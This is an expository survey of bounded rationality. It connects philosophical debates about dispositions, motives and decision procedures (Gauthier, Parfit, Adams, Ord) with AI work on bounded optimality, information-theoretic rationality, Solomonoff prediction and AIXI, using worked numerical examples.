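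This inference is close to Gauthier's, but it concerns a procedure instead of a disposition. If it succeeds, people have less need to bind themselves. A saver who locks her money away gives something up for a result she could have achieved by following through on her plan. Andreou suggests that such devices may be needed only to make up for a failure of rationality, but Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an agent who needs binding may be perfectly rational.

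Andreou then questions the contrast between judging acts directly and judging procedures. Nobody can act intentionally without accepting some constraints on deliberation, and what a person is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. She proposes distinguishing instead between evaluating something as a whole and evaluating it through time. She suggests that acts and procedures will not receive conflicting verdicts as long as both are evaluated in the same way.

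In the traveller's case, this suggests that the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit comes from mixing the two kinds of evaluation. Premise 1 is about the value of a disposition over the whole journey, while the ordinary view is about the act of paying once the traveller is home. Over the whole journey, being trustworthy, getting the lift and paying for it is better for him than a night in the desert. Considered only from the time he gets home, both the payment and the disposition to pay just make him worse off, as MacIntosh said. Each way of judging is internally consistent, but the traveller still needs a reason to use one over the other when he decides whether to pay.

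## Choosing the best program instead of the best act, 1987 to 1997

Someone who builds an artificial agent has a practical reason to judge procedures instead of acts. She writes a program that produces all the agent's acts instead of choosing each one herself, so the program is what she can improve. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) developed a standard of rationality for programs.

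### Horvitz and the cost of a late answer

In the 1980s, many researchers wanted medical programs to reason with probability theory and expected utility, but the calculations were often too slow. Gregory Cooper showed that calculating probabilities in a belief network, a diagram of which facts bear on which others, is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

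*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 1987) is about what a program should do when the full calculation would take too long. Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, observed that the axioms of decision theory require consistent beliefs and preferences but don't specify which shortcut to take. He wrote that limited resources can "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics", because a rough method can have a higher expected value than the complete one if delay is harmful enough.

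Horvitz divided the value of running a computation into two parts. Its object-related value is the expected benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as what is wrong with a patient. Its inference-related value is the cost of the computing itself, including delay and any trouble a doctor has in following the program's reasoning. The net result is the comprehensive value,

V_c = F(V_o, V_i, φ),

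where V_o and V_i are the two parts, F is the function that combines them, and φ stands for any facts about how they interact.

In Horvitz's example, a patient in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a program must estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition before deciding on a costly treatment. The program can use random simulation, which becomes steadily more precise, or it can simplify its model of the illness by leaving out the less important connections. The simplified model gives a better estimate than simulation at first but a worse one in the long run. A doctor specified in advance how fast an answer loses value while the patient waits. The program multiplies the object-related value by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0, so the comprehensive value peaks and then declines even though the estimate is still improving.

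When urgency is moderate, simulation has the higher peak. If the patient's oxygen level becomes critical, the simplified model does better. If blood pressure collapses, the best response may be a stored rule that needs almost no computing.

Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for choosing the available strategy with the highest comprehensive value for the problem at hand. In a footnote, he accepted that somebody must limit the effort spent on this choice, by experience or rule of thumb, to avoid a regress of deciding how to decide.

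### Four notions of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian 1995) gives bounded optimality a wider meaning. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian compared four candidates for a property that AI researchers could prove a system has and that would be worth having in practice.

A *perfectly rational* agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has received. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing which act to choose takes time.

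A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian thought much AI research had aimed at this property and then relied on trial and error to make the programs usable.

A *metalevel rational* agent performs the best possible combination of computations and action for each decision. This is one interpretation of Good's type II rationality. But selecting the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

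A *bounded optimal* agent behaves as well as its computing resources allow. This standard applies to the whole program, including any parts that control the rest. If a program spends too long deciding what to think about, it behaves worse and scores lower. The standard therefore accounts for time spent on metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to think and in what way, without requiring the program to calculate how that time affects its behaviour.

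### The definition of the best program

Russell and Subramanian's definition distinguishes an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. An agent function specifies what the agent does at each moment, given everything it has perceived so far. A program running on a machine produces one such function. The machine runs the program one step at a time, and the agent may compute for many steps without acting while the world changes.

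In slightly simplified notation, the value of a program is

V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × U(effects(Agent(l, M), e)),

and the bounded optimal program is

l_opt = the l in L_M for which V(l, M, E) is greatest.

Here *M* is the machine, *L_M* is the set of all programs it can run, and *l* is one of those programs. *E* is a class of environments, *e* is one of them, and *p(e)* is its probability. *Agent(l, M)* is the agent function that results from running *l* on *M*. *Effects* gives the whole history of the environment when that agent acts in it, and *U* is the utility of that history. The sum runs over all environments in *E*, so *V* is the program's expected utility.

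Perfect rationality uses the same U and probabilities but selects the best of *all* agent functions, including those that no program on M could produce. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if some program on M produces each output at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires a program that produces the output eventually. For example, a chess program could in principle search to the end of the game and find the best move, but it would lose on time before it finished.

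A bounded optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must do as well as any other. But finding it is difficult. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they could not yet say which was best at chess.

They compared their approach with the move in ethics from judging acts to judging rules. They attributed that move to conflicts between individual and social rationality, not to the difficulty of computing, but Mill had already defended relying on rules because people lack the time to calculate. Their example from game theory is closer to their own approach. If two players with unlimited computing power play a known, fixed number of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If each must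 instead choose a machine with a limited number of internal states to play for them, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round.

### A quick heuristic against an exact solver

Suppose a computer plans van deliveries. The best route for each delivery is worth 100, and each second the driver waits subtracts 1 from that value. The computer can run either of two programs. An exact solver always finds the best route but takes 30 seconds. A heuristic takes one second and finds the best route for nine deliveries in ten. The remaining deliveries are hard, and for those the heuristic picks a route worth only 60.

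The solver's average result is 100 − 30 = 70. The heuristic's routes are worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 on average, and subtracting 1 for waiting leaves 95. If these are the only two programs, the heuristic is bounded optimal, although it picks the wrong route for one delivery in ten.

The example also separates the four notions:

| Notion | What the agent does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Picks the best route instantly | 100 |
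| Metalevel rationality | Uses the heuristic for easy deliveries and the solver for hard ones, and needs no time to tell them apart | 96.1 |
| Bounded optimality | Uses the heuristic for every delivery | 95 |
| Calculative rationality | Uses the solver for every delivery | 70 |

For a hard delivery, the heuristic earns 60 − 1 = 59, while the solver would have earned 70. The program therefore picks the wrong route and does the wrong amount of computing. It still does better overall because it cannot identify which deliveries are hard. If a half-second test could identify them, a program that used it would average 95.6 and replace the heuristic as the best program. A two-second test would not be worth running, because it would reduce the average to 94.1.

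### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian proved that they could construct bounded optimal programs for a simple kind of machine. Their main example is a mail sorter that reads each letter's postcode and sends the letter to a bin. The sorter scores 1 for the right bin and 0 for the wrong one, and it can reject a letter it cannot read reliably. It must act before the next letter arrives, and letters arrive at irregular intervals.

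The sorter has a set of rules for reading postcodes. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a sequence of rules. When the next letter arrives, the sorter acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality rule it has finished running.

The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If each unit of time subtracts a fixed amount *c* from the result's value, it is the single rule with the highest value of *q* − *ct*, where *q* is the rule's quality and *t* its running time, as in the delivery example. If the deadline is uncertain, running several rules in turn may be best, so that the machine has a rough answer ready if the next letter comes early.

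Suppose there are three rules, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs the rules in that order, it finishes the first after 2 seconds and the second after 7, and cannot finish the third in time. There is a 50 per cent chance that the deadline falls when only the first rule has finished, and a 30 per cent chance that it falls after the second has finished. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the most accurate rule would be worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it would usually be too slow.

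One simulation used 40 neural networks of different speeds as the rules. At the most productive sorting rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, without extra computing power. The advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

These proofs cover a narrow class of problems. Each letter is a separate task that has no effect on later ones, and the designer knows the speed and accuracy of every rule. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger set of possible programs.

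### Asymptotic bounded optimality

They therefore proposed a weaker standard, based on how computer scientists compare algorithms. A programmer can often save a little time by replacing one machine instruction with a quicker one, and under the strict definition, a program that misses any such saving may not be optimal. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors like this and ask how fast the running time grows as problems get larger.

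A program *l* is asymptotically bounded optimal, in the worst-case version, if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n₀* such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E) for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀.

Here *n* measures the complexity of an environment, and V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity *n*. *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster, or given *k* times as much memory. In sufficiently complex environments, *l* needs only a constant factor more speed or memory to do at least as well as any other program in the worst case. Russell and Subramanian make the machine faster instead of giving the program more time because the programs they study control their own running time.

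In the delivery example, the exact solver would match the heuristic's score of 95 on a machine six times as fast. But suppose the solver's running time doubles with every extra stop, while the heuristic still takes about a second and its routes stay about as good. Then no fixed increase in speed will let the solver keep matching the heuristic as stops are added, so the solver isn't asymptotically bounded optimal.

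In their main result about this standard, Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program by joining programs that are each best for a known deadline, with the deadlines doubling from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. They prove that this program is asymptotically bounded optimal for every kind of time pressure in a broad family, as long as time pressure does not change which actions are better than others.

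The universal program needs a machine four times as fast as its rival's. Suppose a rival program is interrupted after *t* seconds. The next deadline on the list is less than 2*t*. The universal program includes the best program for that deadline, and finishes it and all the shorter ones in less than twice that deadline, and so in less than 4*t*. On a machine four times as fast, it therefore has an answer at least as good by time *t*. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the factor of four is multiplied by the largest constant that any of them needs.

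With the three rules above, the universal program on the faster machine reaches an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. A bounded optimal sequence on the original machine reaches 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven.

The universal program may still lack a rule for when to stop. If an answer loses value with each second of computing, somebody must set an aspiration level, a quality of answer at which the program stops looking, much like the price limit of Simon's homeowner. The construction also requires already having good programs for each fixed deadline. Finally, an asymptotically optimal program can be a poor choice for the machine somebody owns. For example, a solver that needs six times that machine's speed to score 95 scores only 70 on it.

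### A price on information

Some researchers wanted a theory of limited agents that did not depend on the details of a machine. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, argue that the same regress prevents an agent from fully accounting for the resources its own thinking uses. In their model, the agent searches for a good option until its resources run out. To an outside observer, the agent then appears to have taken those resources into account.

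They describe deliberation as a change in the probabilities with which the agent chooses each option. Let Q(x) be the probability of choosing option *x* before deliberation and P(x) the probability afterwards. The best P is the one that maximises

Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its initial tendencies, and is zero if P and Q are the same. When α is positive, it sets the exchange rate between information and utility, and a higher α means that each unit of information counts for less utility. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

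Suppose an agent is initially equally likely to choose either of two options, with utilities 1 and 0. If α is 0, it remains equally likely to choose either. It chooses the better option about 73 per cent of the time if α is 1, and about 95 per cent if α is 3. As α increases without limit, the agent approaches perfect rationality.

An agent can choose options with these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an option at random according to Q and accepts it with a probability that depends on how close the option's utility is to the best attainable. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Ortega and colleagues describe this as a random form of satisficing. The expected number of draws depends on α and on how common good options are, but not on the total number of options. In a simulation with a million options, the agent usually inspected only a small fraction of them.

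Like bounded optimality, this standard endorses a process that sometimes selects a worse option. The delivery heuristic does so because a better method would take too long on a particular computer, whereas here the single number α represents every limitation. This makes the mathematics simpler and more general, but Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to running time or memory. An engineer therefore can't work out the right α from a computer's specifications. The random search also needs a target at least as high as the best attainable utility, which the agent must get from somewhere.

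### Who fixes the machine and the environments

Which program is boundedly optimal depends on the machine and the class of environments. On a computer eight times as fast, the delivery solver would average 96.25 and the heuristic just under 95.9, so the solver would become the best program. The solver would also be best on the original computer if three quarters of the deliveries were hard.

If the class of environments is too narrow, the standard becomes trivial. Suppose the class contains only one delivery. The best program then outputs the best route for that delivery without searching. It is bounded optimal for that class, even though it would be useless for any other delivery. It resembles the person who stops deliberating on a whim at exactly the right moment. A useful class has to include other situations the program might have faced, and somebody has to assign them probabilities.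 In Russell and Subramanian's account, the designer does this. If the probabilities express the designer's beliefs, the standard is closer to subjective than to objective rightness, but the beliefs are not the program's own.

It can also be unclear where the machine ends and the program begins. Many current AI agents consist of a language model and a "harness", the surrounding software that calls the model repeatedly and manages its memory and tools. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) counts model calls, context, storage and verification among an agent's resources, and points out that two agents with the same model can need very different numbers of calls for the same task. A developer who cannot alter the model would treat it as part of the machine and look for the best harness. A company that can retrain the model has many more programs to choose from, so an agent that is optimal among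 the developer's options might not be optimal among the company's.

The computer scientist Ian Foster argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) that we may need to judge the quality of an agent's decision relative to the information, time and resources available when it was made. An agent that fails to achieve its goal may still have behaved correctly if the failure was reasonable under those limits.

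Foster suggests several tests. One sets a threshold for a good enough result, adjusted for the agent's resources. Another measures regret, which is how far the agent's performance falls below that of an optimal policy with full information. These tests are easier to apply than bounded optimality because nobody has to identify the best program, but their results for the same agent can differ. The delivery heuristic falls short of perfect rationality by 5 on average, and we can't tell from this figure whether the computer could have run a better program. Foster also proposes limits that an agent must never cross, such as causing irreversible harm, and recommends enforcing them with separate software. A program chosen only for its average results could cross such a limit if the disaster were rare enough.

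### Whether the program has a reason to accept the standard

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the utility function is external to the agent and describes the problem its designer wants to solve. A program may represent that function but need not. The mail sorter can be bounded optimal without having any goals. The designer has a reason to want the best program, but that alone doesn't give the program a reason to endorse its own design.

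For a program that can reason about its own choices and has the designer's goals, the two points of view often agree. Suppose the delivery program could detect a bad route and correct it in time. If such corrections raised its average score, after counting the resources they used, the best program would already make them. The heuristic's mistakes remain only because avoiding them would lower the average score. Parfit's islander, by contrast, knows that giving up the coconut would save his life and refuses anyway.

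The agreement relies on the formal model's assumption that the environment's next state depends only on its present state and what the agent does. Nothing in the environment responds to the program itself, so the model leaves out the driver in the desert who can see whether the traveller will pay, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem if it forecasts choices by inspecting the agent. A designer could extend the model to include them. The best program for the traveller would then be one that pays on arrival, although keeping the money would be better for him by that point.

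Russell's position in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) would avoid this conflict. He says the notion of a rational action "does not make sense for bounded systems", and that one can ask only which configuration will do best on average. On this view, the traveller's program is the best one, and there is no further question about whether paying is rational.

The definition of bounded optimality ranks programs by the histories they produce. It does not require so strong a claim, because the same utilities can also rank the acts available at a particular moment. The account of the mail sorter depends on ranking acts, since it treats the quality of a rule as the expected reward of the action the rule recommends. Limited computing power explains why we should not expect the delivery program to find the best route every time, but not why the traveller should pay, since he needs no further computation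 to see that he would be better off keeping the money.

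## Judging procedures as well as acts by their consequences, 1976 to 2009

Act utilitarians apply their standard to acts, and Russell and Subramanian applied theirs to programs. Some philosophers think that consequentialists should judge acts, programs and everything else that has effects by the same test. Bentham had already written that motives are good or bad "only on account of their effects", but nobody developed the idea much until the 1970s.

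### Jack at Chartres

Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, describes an art lover, Jack, who is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. He planned to stay for the morning but stays all day, so he will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. Late in the visit he studies the sculpture on the choir screen, which he enjoys less than the rest and will not remember well. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped it, but he wants to see everything. By act-utilitarian standards he is acting wrongly. Yet if he had cared enough about utility to skip the screen, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral much less.

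Adams calls one pattern of motivation morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. By this test Jack has the right motives, although they lead him to do something wrong. His enthusiasm keeps him lingering at the screen, but its benefits cannot justify the lingering, because the lingering does not produce them.

An act utilitarian may reply that this is only a roundabout way of telling people to cultivate useful motives, and that cultivating a motive is an act. In answer, Adams distinguishes the motives a person ought to have from those she ought to try to have. Someone who tries to love her neighbours, fails, and does her duty mostly from fear of hell has not lived as well as she would have if she had loved them.

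### Evaluative focal points

Shelly Kagan called the kinds of thing a theory evaluates, such as acts, rules, motives and decision procedures, "evaluative focal points". Direct evaluation means judging a thing by its own consequences, and indirect evaluation means judging it by the consequences of something else.

Rule-consequentialism, the theory Hooker defends, evaluates rules directly, by the results of their widespread adoption, and acts indirectly, by whether they comply with the best rules (Ord, *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, 2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the view to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should choose rules for the good of mankind and then let those rules decide how we act.

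Kagan pointed out that act-consequentialism, which philosophers often call the direct theory, is direct only about acts, since it judges rules by whether they lead people to act rightly. In 2000, he argued that the most plausible consequentialism would be direct about everything, including the weather and sewer systems. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defended a similar view in the same volume and called it global consequentialism. On their version, the right acts, motives and rules are each the ones that produce the most value.

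Pettit and Smith argued that any theory with a favoured focal point ends up putting that thing above good outcomes. J. J. C. Smart had accused rule-consequentialists of "rule-worship", because they would have people obey a generally useful rule even when breaking it would prevent some misery. Pettit and Smith extended the charge to theories that judge acts by motives, as Gitlesen (2016) explains in *Doing the Best We Can't*. Suppose a mad scientist will make millions of people miserable unless certain individuals have malicious motives in the future, but does not care how they act now. Those individuals should try to become malicious. But if right acts are the ones that the motives worth acquiring would cause, they should also act maliciously now, which would do harm and achieve nothing.

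### What the older theories leave out

Consequentialists usually answer the charge that their theory is self-defeating by saying that people should decide in whatever way works best. Ord (2005) examined this answer in *Consequentialism and Decision Procedures* and observed that books on consequentialism usually give it little space, although it may imply that consequentialists should stop calculating altogether.

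Ord's doctoral thesis, *Beyond action* (2009), argues that neither act-consequentialism nor rule-consequentialism can adequately assess how people make decisions. Strictly stated, act-consequentialism is about acts alone. Someone could consistently accept it and still hold that a person should follow one decision procedure even though following another would lead to a better outcome. The usual answer to the self-defeat charge therefore relies on a claim about procedures that is not part of act-consequentialism.

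Act-consequentialists can try to fill the gap by evaluating the act of adopting a procedure. Ord objects that adopting one takes time. In *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, Thornley illustrates the difficulty with Sarah, a doctor who secretly kills one person to save five, as in the earlier example. If this does the most good, act-consequentialists must call it right. But the killing suggests that she has ruthless motives and a calculating way of deciding, which would do harm in most other situations. Global consequentialists can say that she has the wrong motives even as she prepares to kill. Act-consequentialists cannot say that she ought to be reforming herself at that moment, because if she did, she would lose the chance to save the five and would still be ruthless for some time afterwards.

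Thornley nonetheless thinks act-consequentialists can explain what is disturbing about Sarah, because her act is evidence that she has acted wrongly in ordinary situations before and will do so again. He adds that procedures are probably easier to change than motives, so the delay matters less for them. This explanation works well when a way of deciding matters mainly because of the acts it leads to. It is less natural for Jack, whose state of mind makes the day better directly, rather than through any act. In Jack's case, Thornley has to say that a person with worse motives has failed to develop better ones.

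Rule-consequentialists evaluate rules for making decisions by asking what would happen if people in general adopted them. A person who asks which procedure would do the most good if she used it is asking a different question. Kagan noted that rules have results only when people accept, teach, mock or flout them. Ord therefore evaluates everything according to the role it fills. The best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best ones for her to instil in somebody else, and the same is true of procedures. However, filling a role best is not enough to create an obligation. If killing Helen would do less harm than killing anyone else, she is the best person for Maxwell to kill, but he ought not to kill anybody.

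### Two verdicts on one visit

Jack's case also applies to decision procedures. Suppose he can tour the cathedral either by following his interest or by weighing each stop against the time it takes. A day of following his interest is worth 100 to him, and constant weighing would reduce that to 70. Lingering at the choir screen lowers the day's value by 10 on balance.

| | Lingers at the screen | Leaves in time |
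|---|---|---|
| Follows his interest | 90 | 100 |
| Weighs each stop | 60 | 70 |

If he follows his interest he will linger, and if he weighs each stop he will leave. Global consequentialists then reach two verdicts:

| What they evaluate | Its value | Value of the alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following his interest | 90 | 70 | Right procedure |
| Lingering | 90 | 100 | Wrong act |

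An indirect theory would remove the mismatch but would have a drawback either way. If the best procedure determined which acts are right, lingering would be right even though it makes the day worse. If the right acts instead determined which procedure is best, Jack should weigh each stop, and his day would be worth 20 less.

The numbers have the same pattern as those in Newcomb's problem. Leaving is worth 10 more whichever procedure Jack uses, just as taking the second box is worth $1,000 more whatever the predictor foresaw. The pattern does not depend on a moral theory, so one can apply the global view to expected utility.

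### Whether the verdicts conflict

Hooker finds it paradoxical to recommend a procedure and condemn the act it selects. Julia Driver describes the problem as conflicting guidance, because Jack wants to know what to do and seems to get two answers.

*Beyond action* contains a case that makes the combination look less strange. Penny wades into a river and saves a drowning boy. Later she is so proud of herself that she takes the afternoon off and breaks a promise to help a friend move house. Nobody would call a theory incoherent for implying that the rescue was right and led to something wrong.

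Penny could have kept her promise, though. The case is harder when a person cannot do what is right without also doing something wrong. Many people accept the principle that if you ought to do one thing and cannot do it without doing another, the other is permissible. Ord rejects this principle, and Gitlesen gives a simple reason for doing so. Suppose someone ought to save a village and can do it only by blowing up a guard post with guards inside. The principle would allow her to blow up the post even if she then let the village burn.

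Ord also suggests that claims about what someone ought to do are incomplete until we specify the alternatives. Brian is deciding whether to stay at home or go to the pub. Staying at home and working would be best, but if he stays he will slump in front of the television, which would be worst. He ought to go to the pub rather than stay at home, and he ought to stay at home and work rather than go to the pub. These claims are consistent because they compare going to the pub with different alternatives. Similarly, Jack ought to follow his interest rather than weigh each stop, and ought to leave the screen rather than linger.

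This removes the contradiction, but Jack still has to know which comparison to act on. That depends on what he is able to do.

### Whether Jack can do both

Adams thinks Jack can leave. He imagines that Jack was once an excessively conscientious utilitarian who took "capriciousness training" to cure himself. A defender might say that taking the training was right and that lingering is now an inescapable part of that decision, as hitting the ground is part of jumping from a burning building. Adams replies that Jack, unlike a person in mid-air, still has a choice, because he could walk away if he wanted to.

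If Adams is right, the outcome worth 100 is available, and Gitlesen sees no conflict. Jack ought to follow his interest and also leave in time, and if he lingers, the fault is his. But if the procedure really does fix the act, only the outcomes worth 90 and 70 are available. Building on work by Elinor Mason, Gitlesen argues that in this case Jack ought to follow his interest and does nothing wrong by lingering, since nobody ought to do what they cannot do. Gitlesen therefore revises Ord's criterion to take account of everything that a motive or procedure rules out.

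Gitlesen points out that the link between a procedure and the act it selects is partly logical. Someone who decides by some method and then does something else has arguably not followed the method. She may still accept the method, if accepting it only means believing it is the best one to follow. One could also treat the departure as part of a better procedure, such as following one's interest except at dull choir screens. Jack would then need a way to spot the exceptions without spoiling his day, much as the delivery program's test for hard routes had to take less time than it saved.

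An agent may also be able to do something he will not do. Suppose that lingering would lose Jack 40 instead of 10, and that in the morning he can foresee that he will linger, though he could leave. Following his interest would then bring him 60, and weighing each stop would bring him 70. On a theory of Feldman's that Ord discusses, Jack should still follow his interest, because the best outcome open to him includes it. Ord prefers to judge options by what would actually happen, so on his approach Jack should weigh each stop. He warns that the other approach would cause great trouble if people used it to guide their choices.

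Parfit challenged the appeal to what people cannot do. If a person's desires and beliefs fully determine her acts, she can never act differently while they stay the same. If "cannot" covered this kind of impossibility, nobody would ever act wrongly. Parfit concluded that a person can do something, in the relevant sense, if she could have done it with different desires. Jack can leave in that sense even if his present state of mind makes leaving impossible, so both verdicts apply again.

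In *Right Motive, Wrong Action*, Louise (2006) argues that consequentialists have to accept such conflicts. In her example, a demon will make everyone miserable for ever unless she takes a drug that will turn her into a torturer. If she takes it, the only unhappiness will be what she causes. She ought to take the drug, but Louise and Parfit think that the torture would still be wrong. Gitlesen replies that if she truly cannot stop herself, the least harmful torture available to her is not wrong, however odd that sounds.

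Gitlesen's case against Parfit's sense of "can" is strongest for subjective rightness, because using that sense would require people to do things they know they cannot do, given their desires. For objective rightness, he argues that determinism is a problem for every moral theory, since the physical world would leave each person only one possible act. He would either give up objective rightness or deny that it is limited to what people can do, but he admits that none of the solutions is perfect.

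### Whether "right" adds anything to "best"

Chappell (2009), in *Ord on Global Consequentialism*, argues that global consequentialists have no distinct view. Every consequentialist already ranks outcomes, and can use that ranking to say which motives or procedures it would be best for someone to have. Calling those procedures "right" only restates this.

Chappell thinks that when we have reason to want an act to happen, the agent may also have reason to do it. We may want a temperate climate too, but a climate cannot have reasons to be temperate. Chappell therefore does not see what it could mean to say that Michael should follow procedure Y when X would be better. If it means that Y would be more rational, global consequentialists give the wrong answer, because the most fortunate procedure need not be the most rational. In Schelling's example, the man is better off while the drug makes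 him decide irrationally.

Ord replied in the comments on the post that a ranking of outcomes ranks states of the world, and implies nothing about motives until someone adds a principle that connects the two. He gave the example of ranking motives by how likely Hamlet would be to have them, which would make dark and brooding motives the best. He also thought that people can have reasons to be compassionate, not just reasons to act. Chappell answered that it makes no sense to call a motive best for someone to have, all things considered, while thinking it bad that she has it. He allowed that there might be a few more kinds of reason than he had listed, but denied that anyone has reasons to bleed.

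Procedures are a harder case for Chappell than climates, because following a procedure is something people do. A reader suggested that a person might have reason to follow a procedure, apart from any reason to want to follow it or to make herself follow it. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends a version of the view that covers only the types of thing that can properly be right or wrong, and she thinks decision procedures are arguably among them.

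If Chappell is right, the numbers in Jack's case stay the same. Following his interest is still the best procedure, and lingering is still the wrong act. But only the verdict on the act concerns what Jack ought to do, so he ought to leave, and having the best procedure gives him no reason to stay.

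## Whether uncomputable ideals bind limited agents, 1963 to 2026

The dispute about Jack depended on whether he could leave the choir screen. Some standards of rationality require things that no person or computer could do, such as being certain of every logical truth. The laws of probability give each logical truth a probability of 1, however complicated it is, and expected utility theory uses probabilities that obey those laws.

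Savage's bettor, who is supposed to know a remote digit of π, could at least compute it given enough time. Other problems are uncomputable, which means that no program could solve them in every case, however much time and memory it had. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that one such problem is telling whether a program will ever finish. If a checking program could always tell, one could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's answer, which would make the checker wrong. In the same year, Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that telling logical truths from other statements is also uncomputable. No program can therefore assign certainty to every logical truth while leaving all other statements open.

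### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any sequence of 0s and 1s. Since such a sequence can in principle encode any observations, this would be a method for learning about anything. It considers every program that would print the digits seen so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the weight of a sequence x as

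λ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p).

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, except those that only add unnecessary code to another program on the list. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then λ(x1)/λ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the first ten digits are all 0, and only two programs fit them. One is 5 bits long and prints 0s for ever. The other is 10 bits long and prints ten 0s followed by 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024, so the probability that the next digit is another 0 is 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

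If a computable process generates the sequence, even one that involves chance, the method's predictions almost certainly converge on the correct probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a related guarantee for any method that combines a pool of predictors in this way. Each prediction's loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the digit that occurred. The combined method's total loss never exceeds that of a predictor with starting weight w by more than −log₂ w, because the combined method assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor does. For a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10, however long the sequence.

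Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly, because finding the weights would require knowing which programs will eventually print the observed digits. That would require solving Turing's halting problem.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown in 1963 that no computable method could be this reliable. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of learning from evidence. Putnam wanted such a method to detect every computable pattern eventually, and he wanted the method itself to be computable. He proved that no method can do both. The argument goes roughly as follows:

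1. Take any program that reads the digits so far and outputs a probability that the next digit is 1.
2. Write 0 as the first digit.
3. Run the program on the digits written so far. If it gives a probability below one half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
4. Repeat step 3 for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because a computer can carry out these steps. But from the second digit on, the predictor never assigns the actual next digit a probability above one half, so it does no better than a coin toss.

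For example, suppose the predictor estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of digits so far + 2). After 0 it gives 1/3, so the next digit is 1. After 01 it gives 1/2, so the next digit is 0. After 010 it gives 2/5, so the next digit is 1. The sequence is 010101…, and the predictor never detects the alternation. A programmer could add a test for alternation, but steps 1 to 4 would then produce a different sequence that the improved predictor also fails to predict.

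Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because nobody can carry out step 3 with it. One can approximate its probabilities by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimates eventually settle on the right values, but they may move away from them first, and there is no general way to tell when they are close. Mathematicians call such quantities limit computable. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, nobody can carry out the method.

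### Hutter's AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent called AIXI, which chooses acts and receives rewards. A policy specifies an act for every possible history of acts and observations. AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν),

where ν is a possible environment, w(ν) is its weight, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward from following π in it. The sum covers every environment in a very broad class. AIXI thus maximises expected utility with prior probabilities that come from a programming language instead of from anyone's opinions.

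Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, hold that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable to guide practical research. They proved that AIXI as originally defined fails this test. One reason is that when two acts have exactly the same value, no finite computation can confirm the tie, and the act that looks better may keep changing as the estimates change. The other reason is that the original definition of long-run value counts only futures in which the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter changed this definition and settled for an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. That agent is limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also describes a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best possible reward falls to zero over time.

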